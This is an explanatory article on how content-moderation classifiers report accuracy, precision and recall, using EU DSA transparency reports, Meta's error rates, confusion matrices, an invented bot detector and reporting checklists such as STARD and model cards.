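The regulation allows platforms to publish corrected reports if they mark the version and date. Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) replaced the February report on 1 April, but the release page doesn't describe the changes. Anyone who quotes Snapchat's figures should say which version they come from.

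Trujillo and colleagues gave Snapchat's report five out of five for consistency. They mainly checked whether the report followed the template and agreed with other records, so a high score doesn't mean the performance figures are sound.

The implied prevalence, *p*, may not match the share of violations in any sample tested. The regulation lets platforms calculate precision from one sample and recall from another, and any of them may have done so. Averaging over classifiers or languages can also produce a prevalence that matches none of the individual tests. A believable result, such as LinkedIn's 6.8%, therefore doesn't prove that the three measures come from the same test. The check is more useful for finding figures that readers shouldn't compare. Facebook's 1.00 and X's 0.9884 look like results from the same kind of test, but the classes in the two tests seem to have had very different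 sizes.

### Which decisions count as automated?

The measures also depend on how each platform distinguishes automated from human decisions. Platforms must send the Commission a record of each moderation decision for a public database, and each record states whether the platform used automation. Trujillo and colleagues compared about 630 million of these records with the platforms' reports for the same six months.

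Platforms' reports often disagree with their database records. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but labelled no database records as fully automated. Pinterest reported very high levels of solely automated action but labelled the decisions in 99% of its records as only partly automated. X labelled nearly all its records as involving no automation. Trujillo and colleagues consider this implausible because X typically acted on content the same day users posted it.

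A platform that counts partly automated decisions as automated will count more true positives for its software, and so get higher recall, than one that counts only decisions made without human involvement. Pinterest's recall of 0.93 and YouTube's 0.0015 may therefore differ partly because the two companies counted different kinds of decisions as automated.

A single company's definitions can also change over time. In August 2025, TikTok (2025) announced an "accuracy rate" of 99.2% for the first half of that year. Its report for the second half, the first to use the EU template, gave an accuracy of 91.8%. TikTok then publicly emphasised its precision of 97.6%. The drop in accuracy could be due to worse software or a new method of calculation, and the three percentages aren't enough to tell which.

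### Meta's two error rates

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the company's mistaken removals as a share of all posted items and as a share of removed items. Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people posted on Facebook and Instagram that quarter. About one in ten of the items it removed should have stayed up, with precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram.

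Both statements can be true because they give the same false positives as a share of different totals. The first total is all content, and the second is removed content, which was less than 1% of the whole. Detector B's errors could be reported in the same two ways, since it wrongly flags only 0.19% of all accounts, but 10.7% of the accounts it flags are genuine.

The rate for all content is relevant to someone wondering how likely Meta is to remove their next post by mistake, while the rate for removals matters more to someone whose post was just removed or to a regulator judging whether the removals are justified. Neither rate shows how many people were affected. Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* that Meta counted more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the quarter.

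Another weakness of the share of all content removed by mistake is that a platform can lower it just by removing less. The same is true of the number of mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that the company had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75% since it began trying to reduce over-enforcement that January. A company that removed a quarter as much content with the same precision would also make 75% fewer mistakes. Precision is harder to improve in this way, though a platform can still raise it by acting only on the clearest cases, which lowers recall.

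Meta supported its claim of progress by reporting that the prevalence of most kinds of forbidden content had stayed level. This is useful evidence, because a large drop in recall should normally leave more forbidden content for users to see. But it can't replace recall, because prevalence can stay level while recall falls if people post fewer violations. Meta also measures prevalence by views, so missed posts that few people see barely affect it.

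Meta reported a steady rate of mistakes in the last quarter of 2025, except for a very brief period when a bug more than doubled the number of false positives. For the first half of 2026, it reported precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, which means about 1 in 11 removals on Facebook and 1 in 12 on Instagram were wrong.

The EU reports for the second half of 2025 gave precision of 96% for Facebook and 97% for Instagram, higher than Meta's worldwide figures. The EU figures cover automated decisions, while the worldwide figures also include decisions by human reviewers. The gap might mean that people make more mistakes than software, perhaps because they receive the harder cases, but it could also come from differences in region or sampling.

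### How Meta estimates precision

Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains the method. Meta samples the content it has acted on, in several languages, and reviewers label each item as a violation or not. Two people may review the same item, with a third to break ties. Meta says it expresses the uncertainty as a 95% range, although the 2026 headline figures are single rounded numbers. (The page's own example describes 9,800 to 9,900 of every 10,000 items as "incorrectly" identified when it plainly means correctly.)

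This sample is suitable for estimating precision but not recall. It covers only "the majority" of enforcement actions under Meta's rules, and if the missing types of action are more error-prone, true precision is lower than the estimate.

A single worldwide precision figure, like an averaged F1, can hide poor results on a rare category. The EU template would reveal more because it requires separate rows for each classifier.

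### Why appeals are no substitute

Platforms have long counted appeals and reversals, and the EU template requires both. The people who appeal are not a random sample of those affected, so the reversal rate should not be treated as an error rate.

Suppose the example platform suspends all 5,120 accounts that Detector A flags. Half of the 1,920 genuine users appeal, as do 5% of the 3,200 fakes, and the platform decides every appeal correctly. It receives 1,120 appeals and reverses 960 suspensions, which is 86% of appeals but only 19% of suspensions. The true share of wrong suspensions is 37.5%. If the appeal form became harder to find and only a quarter of the genuine users appealed, reversals would fall to 9% of suspensions, even though the detector had not improved.

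eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* gives a real example. Independent dispute bodies working under the Act reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. Few users take a dispute that far, and those who do probably have better cases than most. The 52% therefore can't show that platforms get half of their decisions wrong, and it doesn't contradict Meta's estimate of about 10%.

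Appeals provide even less information about recall. Users can appeal when a platform refuses to act on something they reported, but violations that go unreported never lead to an appeal.

A sudden change in appeals can still be a useful warning. Davy reports in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in late 2024, to 66.6 million in a quarter. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Davy infers that at least some of the extra removals were mistakes, though only a labelled sample of removals could show how many.

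### A long argument over publishing error rates

In 2019, outside experts asked Facebook for such figures. They belonged to the Data Transparency Advisory Group, which the company had set up to assess the measures in its public reports. Two Yale professors, Tracey Meares and Tom Tyler, led the group. Its members were not Facebook employees, but the company paid them (Princeton SPIA, 2019).

The panel's first recommendation was that Facebook release accuracy rates, and its second was that Facebook publish appeal and reversal rates separately. In a passage that Davy quotes, the panel wrote that reversal rates "should not stand in as the sole public metric of accuracy". It also called on Facebook to report recall and precision for both human and automated decisions.

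Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) reported that the panel considered the company's internal accuracy audits well designed "if executed as described". The condition was necessary because the panel had no access to user data and did not check the audits. These audits also mean that Facebook was already measuring accuracy when it declined to publish the results.

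Facebook's explanation came from Plumb (2019), in *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts*. Reasonable people disagree about whether some ambiguous content breaks the rules, which makes it hard to say whether a decision about that content was accurate, and therefore to count true and false positives. Plumb wrote that Facebook was trying to make its rules clearer and was looking for a measure that would hold up with or without ambiguous content.

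Disagreement between reviewers is a real difficulty, but it is a weak reason to publish nothing. Suppose reviewers check 400 removals and find 350 clear violations, 20 clear mistakes and 30 cases on which they disagree. Precision is 87.5% if every disputed removal was wrong and 95% if every one was right. Publishing both figures would show readers how much precision depends on the disputed cases. Facebook already published prevalence, which depends on the same kind of judgement about sampled posts. Meta now uses a third reviewer to break ties, which is also workable but hides how often the first two disagree.

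The panel came close to asking for recall in two other recommendations. It wanted Facebook to report the content it acted on as a proportion of all violating content, and to estimate prevalence as a share of posts as well as a share of views. Plumb replied that the first depended on the second, and that the second would require an entirely new labelling effort. Facebook chose its samples by views, so posts that few people saw rarely appeared in them, and any estimate of the number of violating posts would have been very imprecise. The samples could also miss posts that Facebook removed before anyone saw them.

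The cost of estimating recall is a stronger objection to reporting it than ambiguity is. Platforms can't calculate recall by dividing removals by prevalence, because removals are counts of posts and prevalence is a share of views. The stratified sampling that Wei and colleagues propose would reduce the cost. Facebook and Instagram now report recall under the EU rules, so Meta has found some way to estimate it.

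Davy, a former data scientist in the trust and safety team at the design company Canva, argues that the Digital Services Act repeats an old mistake by mostly requiring "operational" metrics, such as counts of removals and appeals, which a platform's systems record automatically. "Evaluation" metrics, such as precision, recall and prevalence, need people to judge whether each decision was right. Davy traces the problem to the European Commission's 2020 consultation, which asked companies what they already published. The final requirements closely resemble what the companies listed.

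Davy recognises Article 15(1)(e) as the one exception, but calls the information that platforms had supplied under it "essentially meaningless" and writes that the implementing act "did not touch on metric definitions". Davy is right that the act doesn't define the measures, but its template has rows for precision and recall, two of the evaluation metrics Davy wants, and the first reports to use the template contain both. Davy also complains that Meta doesn't publish its own estimates, but Meta does publish worldwide precision figures.

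The performance figures the EU requires cover only automated decisions, so a platform can leave out its human moderators' errors. Snapchat's report fills in every row, but the numbers are inconsistent with each other. Davy suggests pressing the largest platforms to support the claims in their annual risk assessments with evaluation metrics. Approved researchers can also request internal data under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. They could, for example, ask YouTube which violations it counted when it calculated a recall of 0.0015.

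## What a complete evaluation report contains

Snapchat's accuracy, precision and recall contradict each other, and readers can't tell which figure is wrong. The four counts of a single confusion matrix would have prevented this, since readers could have calculated all three measures from them. Readers also need to know what the classifier was looking for, which accounts the researchers tested it on, and who decided the right answers. A complete report gives:

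1. The numbers of true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives. Accuracy, F1, MCC and every other measure of a classifier's flags follow from these.
2. Which axis of the matrix shows the truth and which shows the prediction. Someone who swapped Detector A's axes would read its recall as 62.5% and its precision as 80%. Accuracy, F1 and MCC would stay the same, so they would give no warning.
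3. The positive class and its definition. If genuine accounts were the positive class, A's precision would be 99.2% instead of 62.5%.
4. Prevalence in the test set and on the platform. When the two differ, readers need both to restate precision for the platform.
5. The threshold, why the researchers chose it, and which data they used to choose it. Detector B looked more accurate than A only because its threshold was more cautious.
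6. Precision and recall for each class, with confidence intervals such as Wilson's.
7. The trivial baseline's accuracy on the same test set. An accuracy of 97.3% means little until the reader knows that flagging nobody scores 96%.
8. The formula behind any average, because "macro F1" alone can mean two different things.
9. The source of the labels, including how often annotators disagreed and whether they could see the classifier's scores. An annotator who knows that the software suspects an account may be quicker to call it fake.
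10. The same four counts for each major language and type of account. A detector can work well overall and still flag many small businesses that schedule their posts.

### Why counts matter more than percentages

A complete report includes the raw counts, because readers can't recover them from percentages. A test of 1,250 accounts could produce the same percentages as Detector A's 100,000 if A caught 40 of 50 fakes and wrongly flagged 24 of 1,200 genuine accounts. The 95% interval for recall would then run from 67% to 89%, compared with 79% to 81% for a test with 4,000 fakes.

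Counts also make a useless classifier easy to spot. *LLM4SCREENLIT* reproduces results from a benchmark in which language models labeled about 4,500 research papers as relevant or irrelevant. One model had an accuracy of 96.17%. Its counts were 4,324 true negatives, 172 false negatives and nothing else, so it had rejected every paper.

In the same benchmark, the researchers left out papers that a model had failed to classify, so the totals are 4,501 papers for some models and 4,496 for others. Five papers hardly matter, but a bot detector that gave no answer for its hardest accounts would look better than it was if those accounts were left out. *LLM4SCREENLIT* recommends counting unclassified cases as positives, since a person would have to check them.

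The publication itself should include the counts, because offers to supply data later are unreliable. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of 1,792 papers whose authors had said they would share their data on request. For 93% of the papers, they didn't share it.

### Three ways to print the same matrix

Researchers often print a confusion matrix as percentages, which they can calculate in more than one way. The table shows Detector A's four cells as counts, as shares of each true class, and as shares of each predicted class.

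| | Fake, flagged | Fake, not flagged | Genuine, flagged | Genuine, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | 3,200 | 800 | 1,920 | 94,080 |
| Share of true class | 80% | 20% | 2% | 98% |
| Share of predicted class | 62.5% | 0.84% | 37.5% | 99.16% |

Normalising a confusion matrix by true class means dividing each count by the number of accounts in that class. The normalised matrix shows recall and the false positive rate, and makes a rare class as easy to read as a common one. But it omits prevalence, so readers can't calculate precision from it alone.

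Normalising by predicted class means dividing each count by the number of accounts that received that decision. This version shows precision but not recall. Only 0.84% of the accounts that A passes are fake, but they make up a fifth of all fake accounts on the platform.

If a paper doesn't say which version it has printed, readers can tell by checking which percentages add up to 100%. With both versions, they can calculate the prevalence by rearranging the formula for precision. They still can't calculate the number of accounts in the test, so a paper that prints percentages should print the counts beside them.

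### Confusion between several classes

With three or more classes, the matrix also shows which classes the classifier confuses. Suppose another classifier sorts 10,000 accounts into genuine accounts, spam accounts run by people, and bots. Rows show the true class and columns the predicted one.

| | Predicted genuine | Predicted spam | Predicted bot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 9,450 | 60 | 90 | 9,600 |
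| Spam | 40 | 200 | 10 | 250 |
| Bot | 20 | 70 | 60 | 150 |
| Total | 9,510 | 330 | 160 | 10,000 |

The correct decisions are on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. They add up to 9,710, an accuracy of 97.1%. Recall for a class is its diagonal cell divided by the row total, and precision is the same cell divided by the column total. For bots, recall is 60 / 150, or 40%, and precision is 60 / 160, or 37.5%.

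Both scores are poor, but the off-diagonal cells show different causes. The classifier missed 90 bots, labelling 70 as spam and 20 as genuine. If the platform treats spam accounts and bots alike, those 70 errors do no harm. Merging the two classes gives a recall of 340 / 400, or 85%.

The low precision is more worrying. Of the 100 accounts that the classifier wrongly labeled as bots, 90 belonged to genuine users, and merging the classes doesn't help those users. A developer might look for something they share with bots, such as scheduling software, and add more examples of such users to the training data.

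### A one-page report for Detector A

The report below uses the random sample of 1,000 accounts from the discussion of sampling error. The details of the labelling, the threshold and the languages are invented. Ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Item | Detector A |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Asking suspected fake accounts to confirm a phone number; not for automatic suspension |
| Positive class | Fake accounts, as the platform's rules define them |
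| Test set | Random sample of 1,000 accounts, none of them in the training or validation data |
| Labels | Two annotators per account, who could not see A's scores; a third settled 30 disagreements |
| Prevalence | 4.0% in the test set; 3.0–5.4% on the platform, estimated from the same sample |
| Threshold | 0.37, chosen on validation data, counting a missed fake as five times as bad as a wrongly flagged user |
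| Fake accounts (40) | 32 flagged, 8 not flagged |
| Genuine accounts (960) | 19 flagged, 941 not flagged |
| Accounts without a decision | None |
| Fake class | Recall 80% (65–90%), precision 63% (49–75%), F1 0.70 |
| Genuine class | Recall 98.0% (96.9–98.7%), precision 99.2% (98.3–99.6%), F1 0.99 |
| Macro F1 | 0.84, the average of the two classes' F1 scores |
| Accuracy | 97.3% (96.1–98.1%); trivial baseline 96.0% |
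| English-language accounts | 21 of 24 fakes flagged; 7 of 576 genuine accounts flagged |
| Accounts in other languages | 11 of 16 fakes flagged; 12 of 384 genuine accounts flagged |

The last two rows show why breakdowns need counts. Recall is 88% for English and 69% for other languages, but the intervals are 69–96% and 44–86%, so the difference could easily be chance. Classifier A wrongly flags 1.2% of genuine English-language accounts and 3.1% of genuine accounts in other languages. That gap is harder to attribute to chance, although it rests on only 19 false positives. The platform should label more accounts in other languages before deciding whether A is unfair to the people who use them.

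### Rebuilding a matrix from published scores

If a paper gives recall, precision and the class sizes but no matrix, readers can rebuild it:

1. Multiply recall by the number of positives to get the true positives. The remaining positives are false negatives.
2. Divide the true positives by precision to get the number of flagged cases. Subtract the true positives to get the false positives.
3. Subtract the false positives from the number of negatives to get the true negatives.
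4. Round the results to whole numbers, then recalculate the published scores to check that they match.

The study of pregnancy-related Twitter accounts by Davoudi and colleagues is a good test of rebuilding counts from reported scores. About 5% of the 1,652 accounts in its test set were bots, which gives 83 bots and 1,569 non-bots. The best system's recall of 72.4% gives 60 true positives and 23 missed bots. Its precision of 67.8% gives 28 or 29 false positives, which leaves about 1,540 true negatives. These counts reproduce the paper's scores for non-bots, 98.5% precision and 98.2% recall.

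But the paper's discussion of errors mentions 25 missed bots, not 23. Missing 25 of 83 would have put recall at about 70%. The discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusions, but a printed matrix would have shown which number is right. The paper otherwise reports its methods well. Davoudi and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.47 for Botometer's scores using only the training data, and they checked their annotators against each other on 1,000 accounts, with a kappa of 0.93.

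The second step fails when a classifier has no true positives, because its precision is then zero or undefined, however many false alarms it raised. Readers who have specificity instead of precision can calculate the number of false positives by multiplying the number of negatives by one minus specificity. Rounding can change the result a great deal. If a paper gave A's specificity as 98%, the unrounded value could be anywhere from 97.5% to 98.5%, which on the example platform means between 1,440 and 2,400 false positives and a precision between 57% and 69%.

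### What existing guidelines ask for

Three well-known guidelines cover parts of the list. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposes that developers release each model with a one- to two-page document describing its uses and performance. REFORMS, written by 19 researchers from several disciplines, is a 32-item checklist for science that relies on machine learning. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) is a 30-item medical standard for studies of diagnostic tests, which are often for rare conditions too.

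| | Model cards | REFORMS | STARD 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four counts | No, but asks for four error rates | No, but asks for class sizes | Yes |
| Intended population or use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Threshold and reason | Yes | Not named | Yes |
| Measures of uncertainty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Baseline | Not named | "Appropriate baselines" | Not named |
| Label source | Left to the data set's documentation | Yes | Yes, with the reason for choosing it |
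| Results by group | Yes, including combinations of groups | Not named | Only if the researchers analysed them |

The STARD checklist for studies of diagnostic tests comes closest to describing a complete report. Researchers who follow it include a cross tabulation of test results against the truth, which is a confusion matrix. They also say whether they fixed the threshold in advance or found it by exploring the data, and whether the people who decided the diagnoses knew the test results. Bossuyt and colleagues stress that a test's sensitivity and specificity vary with the kinds of patient tested. A bot detector's sensitivity and specificity likewise vary with the kinds of account it is tested on.

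The four error rates on a model card are the false positive rate, the share of positives missed, the share of flagged cases that are negative, and the share of unflagged cases that are positive. For Detector A, these are 2%, 20%, 37.5% and 0.84%, which are the errors in the two normalised matrices. Readers of a model card that follows the proposal can therefore work out every proportion, including prevalence, but can estimate the number of test cases only roughly, from the confidence intervals.

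One of the two sample cards, for a toxic-comment classifier, doesn't give these rates. Mitchell and colleagues instead report a variant of the ROC area for comments mentioning different groups of people, measured on artificial sentences. This breakdown usefully showed that the first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian" and that a later version did much better. But a moderator couldn't tell from the card what share of flagged comments would be toxic.

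REFORMS is strongest on whether a result applies beyond the test data. It has researchers name the population their claim is about, explain why the data represent it, and justify their choice of measure. Despite the checklist's general wording, Kapoor and colleagues exclude commercial prediction systems and research that mainly develops new methods. The checklist would apply to a study that used a detector to measure bots in an election debate, but not necessarily to the paper that introduced the detector or to a platform's own classifier.

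### How often researchers publish these details

Studies of several fields suggest that most papers omit the confusion matrix. *LLM4SCREENLIT* found it in only 7 of 29 papers on using language models to select research studies. Another 4 gave enough information to rebuild it, and the other 18 did not. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*, a medical review, tried to rebuild missing matrices and found that many studies gave too little information to do so.

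Many papers don't report measures suited to imbalanced classes. *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation* (2025) examined 101 papers on emotion recognition and found that only 38 reported F1 or complementary measures such as precision and recall. The closest evidence for social media is *A Systematic Review of Machine Learning Approaches for Detecting Deceptive Activities* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2024). It reviewed 36 studies of fake news, spam and fake accounts, and described over-reliance on accuracy with imbalanced data as a common flaw.

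The quality of reporting on where labels come from also varies widely, according to Kapoor and colleagues. They cite *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (Geiger, Yu and colleagues, 2019), which investigated whether papers that apply machine learning to social computing report the source of their human labels.

Requiring a checklist helps only partly. The journal *Radiology* made the STARD checklist mandatory in 2016. Stahl, Tietz and colleagues (2023), in *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory*, compared its papers from 2015 and 2019. The median paper went from 18 of 29 items to 19.5. The share with a diagram of how patients moved through the study rose from 38% to 96%, but the share with a cross tabulation (the confusion matrix) rose only from 2 of 39 papers to 3 of 27. All 27 papers from 2019 gave estimates of accuracy with a measure of their uncertainty. The researchers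 must have had the counts to calculate those estimates, so reporting the counts would have taken almost no extra work. An editor who wants the matrix probably has to request it specifically and check that it is included.

### Objections to publishing so much

Platforms may worry that a detailed report would help spammers evade detection, but the risk depends on which details it includes. The four counts show how often a detector fails, but not which features it uses or how to fool it. The numerical threshold is also of little use to spammers who can't see the scores. A platform that is still worried could instead publish its reason for choosing the threshold and the resulting error rates. Mitchell and colleagues say that model cards shouldn't force companies to reveal proprietary training methods.

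Publishing breakdowns is riskier than publishing overall counts, because a spammer who reads that recall is only 69% outside English knows to avoid English. Spammers can learn much the same by creating accounts in several languages and seeing which survive, but that takes time and money. A reasonable compromise is to publish results for broad groups and give the finer breakdown to regulators and approved researchers. Keeping the overall counts secret is harder to justify, especially now that the largest platforms have to publish accuracy, precision and recall under the EU template.

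Another objection is that long reports overwhelm readers and burden researchers. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025) introduced STARD-AI, a version of STARD for tests that use artificial intelligence, in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* warns that STARD-AI's added items make the checklist longer and could discourage people from using it. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that another checklist is a burden, but reply that errors in research based on machine learning are already widespread and likely to get worse without one. They also removed items that would apply to only a few studies and let authors and referees decide which of the rest are relevant.

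The objection is much weaker against the confusion matrix, which has only four numbers. For general readers, a platform can put two sentences above the full table: "Detector A catches about 80 of every 100 fake accounts. Of every 100 accounts it flags, about 37 belong to genuine users."

A complete report can still contain misleading figures. Mitchell and colleagues accept that a model card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and recommend outside audits as well. Researchers can make audits easier by publishing an anonymous file with the label, score and decision for each test case. An auditor could then recalculate every figure and try other thresholds. With access to the accounts, the auditor could also relabel a sample to check the original labels.
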